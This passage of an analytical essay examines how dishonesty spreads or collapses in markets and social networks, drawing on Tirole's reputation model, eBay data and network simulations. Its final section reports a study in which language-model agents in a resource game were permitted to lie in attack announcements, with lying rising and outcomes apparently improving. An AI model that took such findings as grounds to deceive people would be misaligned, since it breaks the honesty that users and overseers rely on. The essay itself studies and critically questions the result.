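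[0.4 + 0.5(1 − 0.9^t)] / [0.4 + 0.5(1 − 0.9^t) + 0.055 + 0.25 × 0.9^t]

The last two terms in the denominator represent services that cheat but appear honest. The 0.055 is the share that are dishonest by nature, and the final term represents the opportunists that cheated during the shock.

| Periods after the shock | Chance that a clean record is honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 7 | 79% |
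| 8 | 81% |

Buyers won't offer large jobs until the eighth period, even on this optimistic assumption. An opportunist arriving just after the shock can earn 5 a period by cheating during the seven periods of distrust, for a total worth 19.8 today. The large jobs it would lose from the eighth period on are worth at most 10.5. So it cheats, and the number of cheats doesn't fall. The next newcomers face the same calculation, so buyers never regain their trust, even after every service that took part in the original shock has gone.

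A short crackdown doesn't help either. If an authority made cheating unprofitable for one period right after the shock, new services would be honest for that period. But they would still face six more periods of distrust, so cheating would again be the better choice. With these numbers, a two-period crackdown is also certain to fail, while a three-period crackdown might work.

The trap depends on how much buyers can find out (x). If x were below about 0.31, opportunists would cheat even in a trusting market. If it were above about 0.93, buyers would trust a clean record whatever the group's reputation. Between these values, the outcome depends on the market's history. Work that buyers can't judge probably falls below the lower limit, so honesty would collapse even without a shock.

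Buyers must also be unable to tell how long an agent has been active, because otherwise they would know that a newcomer hadn't taken part in the original cheating. A marketplace could publish the date each account opened, but if cheats can register again under new names, a recent date is weak evidence that the agent is new.

Tirole presents the finding that corruption rises more easily than it falls only as an example, and notes that his model leaves out the possibility that witnesses forget or evidence disappears. If evidence of old offences faded, some opportunists could become honest again and trust might recover sooner.

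### When buyers blame the platform

In another version of the model, customers know only a firm's average quality, and the firm monitors its own workers and fires those it catches doing poor work. Workers then protect the firm's reputation to keep their jobs. The better the reputation, the more customers pay and the more the jobs are worth. If the reputation falls, wages fall too, and workers have less reason to take care. Tirole suggests that a firm in this position might recover only by dismissing everyone, including the honest workers it can't identify.

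A marketplace resembles such a firm in that it can remove sellers, and customers judge it partly by its average seller. But a seller who cheats bears little of the harm to the marketplace. Suppose a buyer would have spent 100 over the next year, split equally among 20 sellers, and one seller's cheating drives the buyer away for good. That seller loses 5 in sales, and the other 19 together lose 95.

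In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis report that eBay buyers draw conclusions about the whole site from single purchases, so a buyer who has a poor experience with one seller is less likely to buy from any seller there again. Ratings gave buyers little warning, because the median seller had 100 per cent positive feedback. Many dissatisfied buyers leave no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis counted positive ratings as a share of all sales. By that measure, the median seller scored about 67 per cent.

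They then tested the measure in an experiment that placed better sellers higher in the search results of a random group of buyers. Those buyers were more likely to return to eBay. The evidence covers the quality of purchases in general, including late delivery and poor packaging as well as false descriptions. It still gives a platform a financial reason to act against overclaims that are profitable for individual sellers, and to use signs of dissatisfaction that the public score leaves out.

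### White lies and selfish lies in a network

Lies can also affect who deals with whom. *Effects of Deception in Social Networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues, 2014) simulates agents who discuss one issue with their neighbours in a network. Each agent has an opinion between −1 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement). Each agent also has a public opinion, which is the average of what it tells its neighbours.

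Agents tell the truth to neighbours with whom they have another neighbour in common. To anyone else, an agent says

τ × its own opinion ± (1 − τ) × the listener's public opinion

where τ is its honesty, from 0 to 1. With a plus sign, the agent shifts its answer towards what the listener seems to think. Iñiguez and colleagues call this a prosocial or white lie. With a minus sign, the agent shifts its answer towards the opposite view, which they call an antisocial lie.

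The link between two agents strengthens or weakens depending on their opinions. If its strength reaches zero, the link breaks and a new one forms elsewhere, usually between agents who have few links. The table shows how fast link strength changes when every agent holds an extreme opinion.

| Private opinions | Public opinions | Change in the link |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 3 |
| Disagree | Agree | 2 |
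| Agree | Disagree | 0 |
| Disagree | Disagree | −1 |

When nobody is honest with anyone outside a close group (τ = 0), white lies produce small, tight clusters of honest agents, weakly linked by dishonest ones. Antisocial lies leave almost every agent isolated. At τ = 0.5, white lies produce two large communities connected to each other, while antisocial lies produce small, weakly connected ones.

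Moderately deceptive agents often connect groups. More of the network's shortest paths pass through them than through honest agents, who mostly stay within their clusters. Completely dishonest agents end up on the margins. This pattern appears with both kinds of lie.

The benefit of white lies is largely built into the rule for links. Public opinions count three times as much as private ones, so two agents who agree only in public become closer almost as quickly as two who really agree. Agents also never suffer from acting on a white lie.

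This makes the result hard to apply to a false claim of competence. Iñiguez and colleagues count lies told for the speaker's own advantage as antisocial, which would include such a claim. But the claim also resembles a white lie, since a translation service that claims expertise tells buyers what they hope to hear. It would strengthen the link in this model. In a market, the link would last only until the buyer discovered that the translation was bad, so overclaims might hold a network together as long as nobody can judge the work.

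All the agents in a simulation also have the same honesty setting, whereas some real people lie much more than others. Iñiguez and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 5 per cent of respondents told half of the lies.

In a later version of the model, Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues let each agent decide in every conversation whether to lie (*Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, 2015). Honesty brings prestige, measured by the agent's number of links, but disagreeing openly risks damaging the relationship. A lie helps the agent fit in but may be discovered. In networks of 100 agents, white lies dominated. Many agents told them constantly, a few were always honest, and antisocial lies were rare and soon faded.

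Removing all punishment for lying made little difference, though the share of liars was slightly smaller without it. Barrio and colleagues compare this with research on schools, where children lied more when punishment was harsh. But the punishment they studied only weakens the link between the liar and the listener, in proportion to the size of the lie. It doesn't expose the liar to anyone else, so we can infer little from this result about public ratings or fines.

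### A game in which permission to lie helped

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that seems to contradict the idea that lying damages a society. Twenty agents run by GPT-5 mini, a small language model from August 2025, compete in a game about a shared natural resource. Each agent has polluting industry, green industry and an army. Every turn, polluting industry uses up some of the resource, and so does any part of an army that green industry doesn't offset. If the resource runs out, all the agents lose.

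The agents falsely believe that green industry can restore the resource. They can attack their neighbours and, in most versions of the game, announce whether and whom they will attack next turn. Some prompts include explicit permission to lie in these announcements. Some also show how truthful each neighbour's past announcements were, which Bhandary and colleagues call reputation memory.

| Condition | Resource retained | Agents surviving |
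|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie, no memory | 40% | 26% |
| Permission to lie, no memory | 46% | 40% |
| No permission to lie, memory | 54% | 32% |
| Permission to lie, memory | 61% | 47% |

When agents were allowed to lie, a larger share of the resource remained and a larger share of agents survived, with or without reputation memory. Attacks also increased, from between 312 and 321 per run to about 345. The share of announcements that were false rose from 44 to 65 per cent.

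Fighting could protect the resource by removing military units that might have consumed it in later turns. Under the rules, if an agent with 8 military units attacks one with 5, both lose 5, and the winner seizes some of the loser's industry. Bhandary and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why more agents survived. But it means that a larger remaining resource needn't reflect greater trust.

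Accurate information could also leave less of the resource. In the game with the largest starting stock, agents with all the other features retained 57 per cent when they learned the resource's true size, instead of 73 per cent. Apparently, they became less careful once they knew that plenty was left.

An announcement counted as a lie whenever the agent's next action didn't match it. This standard is looser than definitions of lying based on what the speaker believes. An agent might sincerely plan an attack, then call it off the next turn after seeing that its target has built a larger army. The 44 per cent rate without permission therefore probably includes changes of plan. Only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements promised peace before an attack. Most of the false announcements threatened an attack that never came or named the wrong target.

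The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Bhandary and colleagues report that runs with announcements retained 42.3 per cent of the resource on average, but the four figures in the table average about 50 per cent. Both averages could be right if most of the runs belonged to the first condition, but then there would be little evidence about the other conditions.

Lies about attack plans also differ from false claims of competence because they can benefit both sides. A false threat may keep a rival's army at home and prevent a battle. A false claim of expertise persuades a buyer to pay for work the seller can't do, so the buyer loses whenever the lie works. Bhandary and colleagues cite simulations of longer interactions by Xu and colleagues, in which deception by language models accumulated and gradually eroded trust.
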